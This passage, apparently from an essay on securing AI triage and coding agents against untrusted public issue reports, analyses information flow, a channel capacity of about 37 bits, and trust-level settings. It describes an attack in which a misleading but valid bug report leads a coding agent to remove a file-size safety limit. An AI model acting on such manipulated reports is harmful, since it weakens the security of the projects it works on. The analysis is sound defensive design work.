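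The public also stays in W(c) for the task folder, but can express much less through it. Suppose the project has 1,000 files of 1,000 lines each, and the record allows 50 kinds of bug and five priorities. A stranger who fully controlled the triage agent could choose among about 125 billion combinations of file, line range, bug type and priority. That is about 37 bits, roughly the information in eight random letters. It is enough to point the coding agent at any part of the code, but not to describe an extra build step.

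**A misleading but well-formed task is the main remaining threat.** Suppose lines 88 to 94 of `parser.py` reject dangerously large files. A stranger reports that the program crashes on valid files and blames those lines. The triage agent produces a record in which every field is valid and every hash matches, and the coding agent removes the limit to fix the reported crash. The tests may pass if none of them covers large files. Only someone who knows why the limit exists is likely to object. Strangers can also flood the queue or exaggerate a bug's priority, and a maintainer who is tired of approving records may stop reading them.

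The redesign would also fix fewer bugs, judging by the results from Jacob and colleagues. For reports that don't fit the fields, a maintainer could write the request by hand, which adds only that maintainer to F(c) for the task folder. Alternatively, the project could give the coding agent an approved, frozen copy of the issue. That puts the public back into F(c) for the agent's pull requests, but not for the code or the registry as long as a maintainer reads every change. The frozen copy is probably better for a small project that already reviews everything it merges. The fixed fields matter more where agents work for long periods without review.

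### The case for an open issue tracker

The maintainers could avoid much of this work by letting the triage agent read only issues from people with write access. That would suit a project whose agents hold powerful credentials and whose maintainers have no time to redesign the pipeline. Cline went further after its incident and stopped using AI triage.

For most public projects, though, a strict check would remove the reports that triage exists to handle, because the people who find crashes have often never contributed code. GitHub Next accepts that triage agents need input from the community, and suggests the "unapproved" level, which admits past contributors but not unknown accounts. GitHub uses that level in its own example of an agent that maintains a repository. Even this setting may hide a bug report filed by someone with no history on the project.

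Somebody would also still have to read the strangers' reports, and a busy maintainer might paste them into task files unread.

It makes more sense to keep the issue tracker open and apply strict checks where agents gain authority. In the redesigned pipeline, the triage agent can read every issue because the worst it can do is propose a bad record. GitHub similarly advises reviewing the output of workflows that read everything before applying it.
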